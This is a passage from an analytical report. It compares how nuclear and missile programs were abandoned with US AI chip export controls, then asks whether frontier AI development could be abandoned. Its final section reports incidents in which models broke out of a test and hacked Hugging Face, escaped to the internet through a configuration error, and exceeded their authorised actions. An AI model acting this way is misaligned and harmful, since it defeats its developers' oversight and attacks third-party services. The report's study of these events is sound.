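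A stock of submarine fuel enriched to 20% would shorten South Korea's route to a bomb if it also had centrifuges, because enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. The submarines alone would not give South Korea an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Countries also have ordinary commercial reasons to want enrichment. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that countries are considering their own plants to protect against supply shocks.

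### How long a restart would take

Suh Kune-yull, a nuclear engineer at Seoul National University, said in 2017 that South Korea could build a nuclear bomb in six months if it pooled its resources. President Yoon Suk Yeol said in April 2023 that it might take less than a year. Both estimates assumed a firm political decision and full access to the country's industry.

South Korea has the raw material. Used fuel from its CANDU reactors is roughly 0.4% plutonium, so about two tonnes would contain 8 kg, the IAEA's measure for a first plutonium weapon. It lacks a plant to separate the plutonium. Engineers at Oak Ridge estimated in 1977 that a country could build a small, crude plant in four to six months and extract enough plutonium for a bomb about a week after starting it. Their estimate did not include designing or testing the weapon. Suh's six-month figure therefore leaves almost no time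 for mistakes, and one to two years seems a more reasonable guess for a first untested device.

Taiwan would probably need longer. It has neither the research reactor nor the separation plant that General Hau was counting on in 1985, and it shut its last operating power reactor in May 2025. The used power reactor fuel on the island contains plutonium, but its quality makes weapons harder to design. Many of the engineers who worked on the old program have retired or died.

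The time a country needs to build a bomb matters mainly in comparison with the time outsiders need to notice. If a restart takes R months and inspectors or spies discover it after D months, foreign governments have R − D months to use their leverage. Demolishing a plant raises R, and inspection lowers D. If R is 18 months and D is 4, Washington would have 14 months to threaten South Korea's reactor fuel and alliance. If South Korea already had a civilian reprocessing plant, R might fall to six months, leaving Washington only two even with equally good inspection. The fact sheet's promise on reprocessing could therefore affect reversibility more than the submarines.

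### What has kept the programs closed

Lost capability best explains why Libya has not restarted its program, because it would have to begin again with almost nothing. It also explains much of Taiwan's case, since Taiwan still faces the threat that prompted its program. It cannot explain why South Africa has built no more bombs, because the country still has the uranium. South Africa has no enemy that would justify a bomb, and Argentina's government does not want a ballistic missile badly enough to lose its access to foreign technology.

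South Korea's restraint is harder to explain, because it has the money, the used fuel and the missiles, and North Korea's arsenal gives it a stronger motive than Park had. Inspection alone could not stop a government that was willing to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The decision holds mostly because of what South Korea would expect to lose by reversing it, including American protection and the nuclear trade that supplies its power stations. If the United States withdrew its troops, as Nixon began to do and Carter planned to do, South Korea would have more reason to want a bomb and less to lose by building one.

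## The conditions under which delay became abandonment

South Korea has not built a bomb mainly because of what it would lose by building one. The five governments that abandoned programs also had a lot to lose in their relations with the United States when they stopped. The table compares their programs with the four nuclear programs that survived. The table's answers are judgments, and several are debatable. A new leader counts only if he took office before the country had a usable weapon.

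| Program | Few foreign suppliers? | Outside leverage? | New leader? | Threat or customer gone? | Reward for stopping? | Inspected removal of hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, missile (ended) | Yes | Strong: debt | Yes: Menem | Customers gone | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea, nuclear (ended) | Yes | Strong: troops, reactor loans | Only after the 1976 suspension | No | Modest | Nothing to remove |
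| Taiwan, nuclear (ended) | Yes | Strong: reactor fuel, protection | Yes: Lee | No | No clear one | Yes |
| Libya, nuclear (ended) | Yes: Khan | Some: American sanctions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa, missiles (ended) | Yes, at first | Strong: loans, trade | Yes: de Klerk | Threat eased | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan (survived) | For the plutonium plant | Some, often waived | Yes: Zia | No | Yes | No |
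| India (survived) | Before 1974 | Little | Yes: Desai | No | None that required stopping | No |
| North Korea (survived) | For centrifuges | Little | Yes, within one family | No | Yes, in 1994 | Frozen, not removed |
| Iran (survived) | At first | Some: wide sanctions | Yes: Rouhani | One threat of several | Yes, in 2015 | In part |

### What the endings had in common

Every program that ended had depended on a few foreign suppliers at some stage, and an outside power had leverage over the country running it. Neither of these two conditions was enough to end a program. Pakistan, India and Iran also depended on foreign suppliers early on, and Iraq had the same suppliers as Argentina for the Condor II. The United States had some leverage over Pakistan and Iran. Each of the other four conditions was missing in at least one program that ended.

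Several of the programs that survived could also buy from countries outside the supplier groups. Lieberman describes in *Happy Birthday MTCR!* how Pakistan bought missiles and complete missile factories from China and North Korea, and how China supplied Iran with the means to make solid-fuel missiles. In *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, Alberque and Wright (2021) credit the MTCR with helping to slow or stop the Condor II. But they judge that a state willing to pay for advanced missiles will probably get them, and that the regime cannot reverse a program unless its members add other pressure or incentives.

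A change of leader does not distinguish the programs that ended from those that survived. All four countries whose programs survived had new leaders, while Libya ended its program under the same ruler and Park himself made both of South Korea's decisions in 1976. A new leader helped end a program only when he had more to gain from stopping than his predecessor did, as Menem had in Argentina.

The threat or paying customer behind the program had disappeared only in Argentina and South Africa. South Korea and Taiwan stopped while they still faced their main enemies. Iran is a partial case, because it kept its enrichment program after the United States overthrew its old enemy Saddam Hussein in 2003.

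Rewards were common in both groups. Removal under inspection usually came after a government had decided to stop, so it helps explain why programs stayed ended more than why they ended. It prevents a restart only if the country cannot easily replace what it gave up. Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium under the 2015 agreement, but by 2021 it was enriching new material to 60%.

Iran is the best evidence that these conditions can coincide without ending a program. By 2015 it faced costly sanctions and had a new president, an offer of sanctions relief and inspectors checking what it removed, yet it agreed only to limit its program. It could already make its own centrifuges, so suppliers had less leverage over it than over the five governments that stopped.

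Two conditions together best separate the abandoned programs from those that were only delayed: the program was unfinished, and an outside power was both able and willing to impose severe penalties for finishing it. The fit is only rough, because Libya was less exposed to American pressure than South Korea or Taiwan, and South Africa's rocket had already flown.

### How dependence on the United States created leverage

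In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that sanctions work mainly by discouraging governments from starting a nuclear weapons program. For this to happen, the threat of sanctions must be credible and the country must depend on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. Miller dates the credible threat to the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws committing the United States to punish countries seeking the bomb. His evidence includes statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

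Sanctions have a poor record against programs already under way. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb*, as discussed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), finds that sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 such cases, or about 14%. Miller thinks this figure understates their effect, because the countries most vulnerable to sanctions mostly never start programs. He set out to explain why nearly a dozen countries started programs between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have since, according to Brown University's summary.

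South Korea and Taiwan started before the laws existed, so on Miller's account they underestimated what they stood to lose. To see why the timing matters, suppose a government values a finished bomb at 100 and the whole program costs 40. A dependent country would lose 120 from an American cut-off, and an insulated country would lose 40. Before the laws, governments put the chance of a cut-off at 25%, and afterwards at 75%. A government continues only if the remaining cost of the program plus the expected loss is below 100.

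| Country and stage | Cost still to pay | Expected loss from a cut-off | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent, before the laws | 40 | 30 | 70 | Starts |
| Dependent, after the laws, not started | 40 | 90 | 130 | Does not start |
| Dependent, after the laws, half finished | 20 | 90 | 110 | Stops |
| Dependent, after the laws, nearly finished | 5 | 90 | 95 | Finishes |
| Insulated, after the laws | 40 | 30 | 70 | Starts |

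These invented numbers illustrate how sanctions can discourage many programs and still fail against most of those they are used on, because insulated countries go ahead anyway. In the example, the same threat stops a half-finished program but not a nearly finished one, so supplier controls can make a threat effective by delaying the program's completion. Lanoszka (2018) makes a similar point in *Atomic Assurance*, writing that the state of South Korea's nuclear program made the country an easy target.

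Miller's critics question how much of this he can prove. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers in Saunders and colleagues, points out that he often judges whether a threat was credible by whether the target complied. Taiwan, for example, may have believed American threats but carried on because it thought it could hide the work or expected the United States to abandon it anyway. Miller agrees that his book needed more evidence of how the targets reasoned, and says few of their documents have been declassified.

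Macdonald also notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began around the same time as the sanctions laws. Miller replies that supplier controls cannot explain why no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program since the late 1970s, while several others have. This reply is good but incomplete, because South Korea and Taiwan shopped mostly in Western Europe and Canada, where Washington could press sellers most easily. Controls may therefore also have affected American allies more than other countries.

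Lanoszka doubts that the United States made an example of South Korea and Taiwan, because it quietly pressed both, to avoid alarming China and Japan. Both also resumed suspicious nuclear work after giving in to that pressure. He concludes that it is much easier to deter an ally from starting a program than to make it stop, which is consistent with Miller's figure of 3 in 22.

### Threatening to withdraw protection

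Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, puts more weight on military protection than on trade. Gerzhoy argues that an ally in danger will be interested in a bomb even if it is protected, because it can never be sure that its protector will stay. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally continues and promise to stay if it stops. The usual view had been that an alliance prevents proliferation by making the weaker country feel safe. According to Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, Gerzhoy finds that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

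Gerzhoy's main case is West Germany between 1954 and 1969. Hundreds of thousands of American troops were stationed there, and West German forces had physical access to American nuclear weapons, yet its leaders still wanted their own. Gerzhoy finds that they gave up this ambition only when the United States combined threats with assurances. Miller finds the evidence convincing but thinks the theory is unclear about how much assurance an ally needs. West German interest revived after the Johnson administration dropped plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, even though the troops remained. Miller also asks why allies do not foresee the threat and avoid starting a weapons program, and suggests that Washington had not yet built a reputation for making such threats.

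A change of government, rather than American pressure, may explain why West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Payne (2026) notes in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* that it signed only after the election of September 1969 made Willy Brandt chancellor. Brandt had led the treaty's supporters, while the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, had led its opponents. Lanoszka also thinks domestic politics explains the decision better than American coercion does. But American pressure could have ruled out a West German bomb before the election, so it may explain why West Germany did not build one, while the change of government explains why it signed the treaty.

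Lanoszka's more basic objection to Gerzhoy's theory is that if fear of abandonment makes an ally want a bomb, threatening to abandon it should make the problem worse. Gerzhoy's answer depends on the ally's protector also promising to stay if the ally gives up the bomb. South Korea's behaviour supports him on this point. Park suspended the weapons project when stopping could still protect the alliance, but let missile work resume once Carter planned to withdraw troops whatever South Korea did. Taiwan had a similar problem in the late 1970s, because the United States was preparing to end their defence treaty whether or not Taiwan kept its promises.

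Lanoszka considers economic and technological dependence the best tool, especially when an ally needs foreign credit and equipment for civilian reactors. South Korea's two decisions of 1976 support both views, since the first followed threats to reactor loans and the second, threats to the alliance.

### Libya, where the ruler stayed

Libya fits Miller's theory poorly, and Gerzhoy's does not apply because Libya had no alliance to lose. Macdonald groups Libya with Iran, Iraq and North Korea as countries where American sanctions had less effect because they depended less on the United States. That helps explain why Gaddafi kept his program for more than thirty years, but not why he gave it up in 2003.

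By then the United States had very little trade with Libya left to cut off, so its leverage came from the threat of force and from what it could restore. Andrew Coe, another of the reviewers in Saunders and colleagues, argues that rewards, like sanctions, should work when they are credible and large enough. Miller replies that he never claimed rewards were generally less effective, and that they mattered in Iran. Libya supports Coe's argument quite well. Gaddafi wanted to end Libya's isolation throughout the 1990s, but he made his last concessions only after Blair had personally promised a positive response.

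Libya is best treated as an exception to the new-leader condition. The condition could be widened to include the officials who gained influence over Gaddafi, but if any change of mind among a ruler's advisers counts, almost every program that ends will meet it, and it will explain nothing. Exposure seems to have had some of the effect that a new leader had elsewhere, because once Britain and the United States knew about the centrifuges, Gaddafi could no longer keep them and still improve relations.

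### Pakistan, where the French plant did not matter enough

South Korea and Pakistan each tried to buy the same kind of plant from the same French company, and both sales were cancelled. Pakistan was already working on centrifuges, so its program continued. This is the clearest evidence that a cancelled sale ends a program only if the buyer has no other promising route, or expects punishment whichever route it takes.

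Pakistan had little reason to expect lasting punishment. Coe argues that American offers of aid failed because Pakistan expected to receive the aid whether or not it stopped its program, and it did receive aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the example above, if the chance of a cut-off falls from 75% back to 25% when a dependent country's program is half finished, the total drops from 110 to 50 and the program continues. Jayita Sarkar, a historian who also reviewed the book, lists Pakistan among several countries for which Washington relaxed its policy when other interests came first. She doubts that a policy with so many exceptions was as universal as Miller claims.

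Miller thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have persuaded Pakistan to give up its program, but that is hard to know given how threatened Pakistan felt by India. Pakistan also had both a second technical route and a protector that needed its help, so the case cannot show which of them saved the program.

### What nine cases can support

Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 combinations of answers, and there are only nine programs, so the comparison cannot measure how much each condition contributed. It can rule out claims that a condition was always sufficient, since one program that met the condition and survived disproves such a claim. The cases also influenced one another. The United States applied most of the pressure and learned from earlier disputes, and Khan supplied Libya as well as two of the surviving programs.

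This section covers these five endings because supplier controls played some part in each. A wider sample would probably make leverage look less necessary. Lanoszka lists 24 countries besides the superpowers with nuclear weapons activities since 1945, 14 of which had ended the work by 2012, though he warns that some of the dates are debatable. Sweden and Switzerland, which he classes as aligned with neither side, stopped around 1970. Australia dropped its effort after the Labor Party came to power.

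Leverage is also easier to find once the outcome is known, as is a government's change of mind. Miller reduces this problem by measuring trade, aid and troops before the decision, but this method would have missed much of the leverage over Libya.

Motives are harder still to establish. Most accounts come from officials with a policy or a reputation to defend, and the records needed to check those accounts are often missing, as in South Korea, or closed, as with most of the American papers on the South African talks.

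## Whether controls on AI chips work as weapons supplier controls did

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Like the controls on missiles and centrifuges, these rules withhold goods that the buyer cannot yet make well itself. But the United States wants to stay ahead in AI and has not asked China to give it up, so the controls could achieve their purpose without ending any program.

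### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Companies train frontier AI on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Making one starts with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) describes how the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have tightened controls on exports of chipmaking technology to China. Chinese factories can print fairly fine patterns by exposing the wafer several times with older machines, but this is slower and costlier.

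A chip factory, or foundry, then builds the circuits of the logic die, the part that calculates. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies. The best process at SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Assemblers place the logic dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. Finally, a data centre links thousands of finished accelerators, and customers anywhere can rent them over the internet.

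| Step | Leading suppliers | Chinese alternative | What the licence rules cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | No EUV machine expected before 2030 | Advanced machines |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC | Advanced dies made abroad for Chinese designers |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix | CXMT | HBM, since December 2024 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei | Chips above set performance limits, since October 2022 |
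| Data centres | Operators in many countries | Chinese cloud companies | Large rentals to Chinese companies, since November 2026 |

### What the United States allows in late 2026

American policy on finished chips has changed repeatedly. In October 2023 the government extended the rules to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip made for China. It agreed to license the H20 again that July, but Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy it. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) puts roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products.

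The Commerce Department put that decision into effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial, a phrase the MTCR also uses, with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The presumption of denial still applies to more powerful chips.

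By May the department had approved sales of more than 879,000 chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell (Goel, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). Few reached China at first. In mid-May, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) cited sources who said that nobody had received a delivery and that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that there had been very few deliveries (HeadTopics, *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, 2026).

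Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed older chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Most of these were probably not part of the $2.4 billion in sales, which would otherwise come to only about $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price.

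The newest rule, announced on 16 November, covers rented computing. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give companies based in China more computing power than about 750 H200s provide. The rule gives existing operators 90 days to comply and exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require technology to verify where advanced chips are (Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*).

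### How much China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its most powerful chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in total computing power is much wider. Huawei's chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million.

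The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's AI chip production more than anything else. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Huawei chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year use Chinese HBM, while half of all its chips this year use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

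These figures come from a model with uncertain inputs, such as factory yields and Huawei's share of Chinese memory. But even at the high end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output this year would be only 6% of Nvidia's. The controls did not create all of this gap. Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before they tightened, so Chinese designers were already well behind. The controls more clearly explain why SMIC cannot buy the machines it would need to catch up.

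### Smuggled chips and rented computing

Chinese companies have much more computing power than Chinese factories supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips reported missing from legitimate supply chains in indictments and press investigations, then allowed for undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while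 Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

Enforcement of the chip controls has been thin. The United States had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. In December 2025, one of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment described in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China*, the officer saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines.

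The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that renting chips remotely, which was legal, provided 24% of China's AI computing power this year and smuggling provided 22%. If both estimates are right, closing the two routes completely would remove nearly half of China's supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to roughly quadruple between 2026 and 2028, or double about once a year. By a rough calculation, a country whose supply grew at that pace would recover from losing half of it in about a year, though it would remain further behind its rivals.

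The November rule will probably leave gaps. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the companies that rent chips in Malaysia, build advanced AI models alongside their commercial services, so officials will find it hard to separate the exempt work from the rest. Some people in the industry also expect small operators to smuggle their chips into China once they can no longer rent them to Chinese customers.

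### What the gap between models measures

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. The usual evidence is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, on an index combining many tests. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

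The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. On short tasks, they matched closed models released four or five months earlier, but they did worse on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

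Other measurements suggest that four months is at the low end. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers prepare for tests they can see.

None of these figures shows how much the chip controls have delayed China. They compare open models with closed ones, but the United States and China each produce both kinds. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Release dates also do not show how long a company had a model before releasing it.

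Even a direct comparison between the countries would not show what Chinese companies would have built without the controls. They trained many of their models on Nvidia chips they had bought legally, rented or obtained from smugglers, so the gap between the countries reflects very incomplete controls. Some developers have also trained their models on the answers of stronger American models, a method called distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats this as one way China makes up for its chip shortage. If distillation works, it narrows the gap without any new hardware. American companies also have far more private funding, which would widen the gap even if both countries could buy the same chips.

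The gap in months is also a poor measure of scale. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China could train a model nearly as good as the best American one and still have far less capacity to run it for users or use it in research.

### Likenesses to weapons controls

Huawei's shortage of memory resembles Argentina's shortage of guidance equipment for the Condor II. In both cases, a few foreign companies made a part that the buyer needed and could not produce well enough at home.

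Buyers have also evaded the two kinds of controls in similar ways. Pakistan bought centrifuge parts when suppliers mainly controlled complete machines. The United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022 but did not restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until two years later, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile it. Front companies in third countries have handled both missile parts and AI servers.

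### Differences in purpose and in the target

The weapons suppliers wanted to keep Argentina, Libya and the others from having the weapon at all. The January 2026 chip rule refers to the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority", and its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capacity below America's. Selling China chips that are 18 months old fits that aim, whereas selling Libya a centrifuge of the same age would have defeated the purpose of the weapons controls.

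The United States kept its own nuclear weapons and missiles while denying them to others, but it was not competing with Argentina to build a better missile than the Condor. American companies are developing the same AI that the controls are supposed to slow in China, so if China gave up, it would leave AI development to a rival. Washington offered Argentina and Libya rewards for ending their programs, but it has not offered China one because it has not asked China to stop developing AI.

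It is also unclear what would count as finishing an AI program. The waiting-time model counts the years until a weapon is complete, but each AI system is useful as soon as it appears, and another follows within months. Even if the controls had caused the whole four-month gap, and shifts that end a program came at a rate of 0.1 a year, the delay would raise the chance that the program ends by only about 3 percentage points.

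China can also pay for substitutes, whereas Argentina could hardly afford to continue the Condor II alone. China has a state-guided fund worth around $138 billion for AI, chips and other advanced technology, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*, and provincial governments have more.

China also has leverage over the United States. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that after China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to restart those shipments. None of the five governments that abandoned weapons programs could threaten American industry in this way.

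### Whether the controls buy time or speed up self-supply

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, adds that scale is increasingly an advantage in frontier AI, because a company with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. DeepSeek's experience supports them. It tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

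Even a few months could be useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have open models of similar skill. Defenders who use that time can benefit even if China does not abandon anything.

Critics reply that China is learning to manage without American chips because they are scarce. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production and probably encouraged more efficient models. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025, and forecasts that China's AI chips will stop depending on foreign supply in 2027 or 2028. But Huawei's leading chip of 2025 was shown in a teardown to contain logic dies from TSMC and memory from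 Samsung and SK Hynix, so some of that growth came from assembling foreign parts.

Epoch AI's analysts expect the hardware gap to last but think controls could eventually help Huawei. As Chinese developers move work onto Huawei's chips, they find faults in its software, and fixing them makes the chips more attractive. Epoch AI thinks this cycle has barely begun, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

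Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, wide adoption and using AI in the physical world than about reaching the most advanced AI first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China could gain an industrial advantage even if the controls on training succeed, because open models need less computing power to deploy and Chinese factories that use them produce data for improving them. This is a good objection to relying on chip controls alone, but it does not show that the controls fail to slow frontier training.

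Washington accepted part of the self-supply argument when it allowed H200 sales. Officials seem to have concluded that selling an older chip could slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing responded by limiting imports and steering companies towards domestic chips, which counts against that conclusion. The controls may have convinced Beijing that it could not depend on American suppliers, or it may have wanted independence anyway, since its plan to lead the world in AI dates from 2017. Either way, relaxing the controls now would probably not stop the Chinese effort, and keeping them makes it slower and more expensive.

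India and Pakistan eventually made many of the items that suppliers had refused them. China has more money and engineers than either had, so the remaining question is how long it will take to do the same. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The forecast assumes that China will not build its own EUV machines by then, and would be much too low if China did.

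## Whether companies or governments could abandon frontier AI development

Chip controls slow China's developers but give them no reason to stop, and they do not restrain American companies. Frontier AI development would end only if the companies or their governments decided to end it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, each paused some of their training, and many of their staff asked for ways to slow the whole field, but neither company has proposed abandoning frontier development.

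### What there would be to give up

Argentina's government cancelled a specific missile, but abandoning frontier AI could mean several things. It could mean ending all training of new frontier models, or ending only training runs that use more than a fixed amount of computing power. It could also mean ruling out one kind of system, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) or an AI that builds its own successor without human help.

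| What developers give up | What they could continue | What outsiders would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier training | Running existing models | Whether anyone is training a new one |
| Training above a computing limit | Smaller models and existing products | How much computing each training run uses |
| One kind of system | Most AI development | What a model can do, and what researchers are trying to build |

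The narrowest ban would burden the companies least, but it would probably be the hardest to check. South Africa's space launcher raised the same problem, because the permitted rocket and the forbidden missile were built on nearly the same production line.

The effect also depends on who stops. If one company gave up frontier training, its engineers and customers could move to its rivals within months, and the field would lose little. Abandonment in the sense used for the weapons programs would require all the leading developers to stop for at least ten years, either by choice or because the governments that regulate them made them stop.

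### The pauses of 2026

In July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on models it meant to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again.

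| Company | What it stopped | Reason it gave | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and the cyber skills of its next model | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier training environments | Security and alignment | Several weeks, after which it resumed most of them |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model's escape to the internet | 11 days |
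| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks |

The September pause ended on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. By late November, however, OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

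In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and to improve alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The blogger StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, the delay gives up nearly half of it. Product releases and smaller research projects continued, however.

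These pauses are good evidence that developers can stop training at short notice and will accept some losses to do so. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". But each company stopped to make continuing safer, and it decided for itself when to restart. The pauses were delays imposed by the developers instead of a supplier, and they give no evidence that either company wanted its next model any less.

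Outsiders have also had to take much of this on trust. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

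Public pledges have been a poor guide to what companies do. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. It then paused anyway in the summer and again in November. The company may have become more worried during the year, or it may prefer pauses it can end whenever it likes.

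### What the developers want from governments

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

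In September Amodei published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. He wanted development to slow, not end. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed slowing down. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month.

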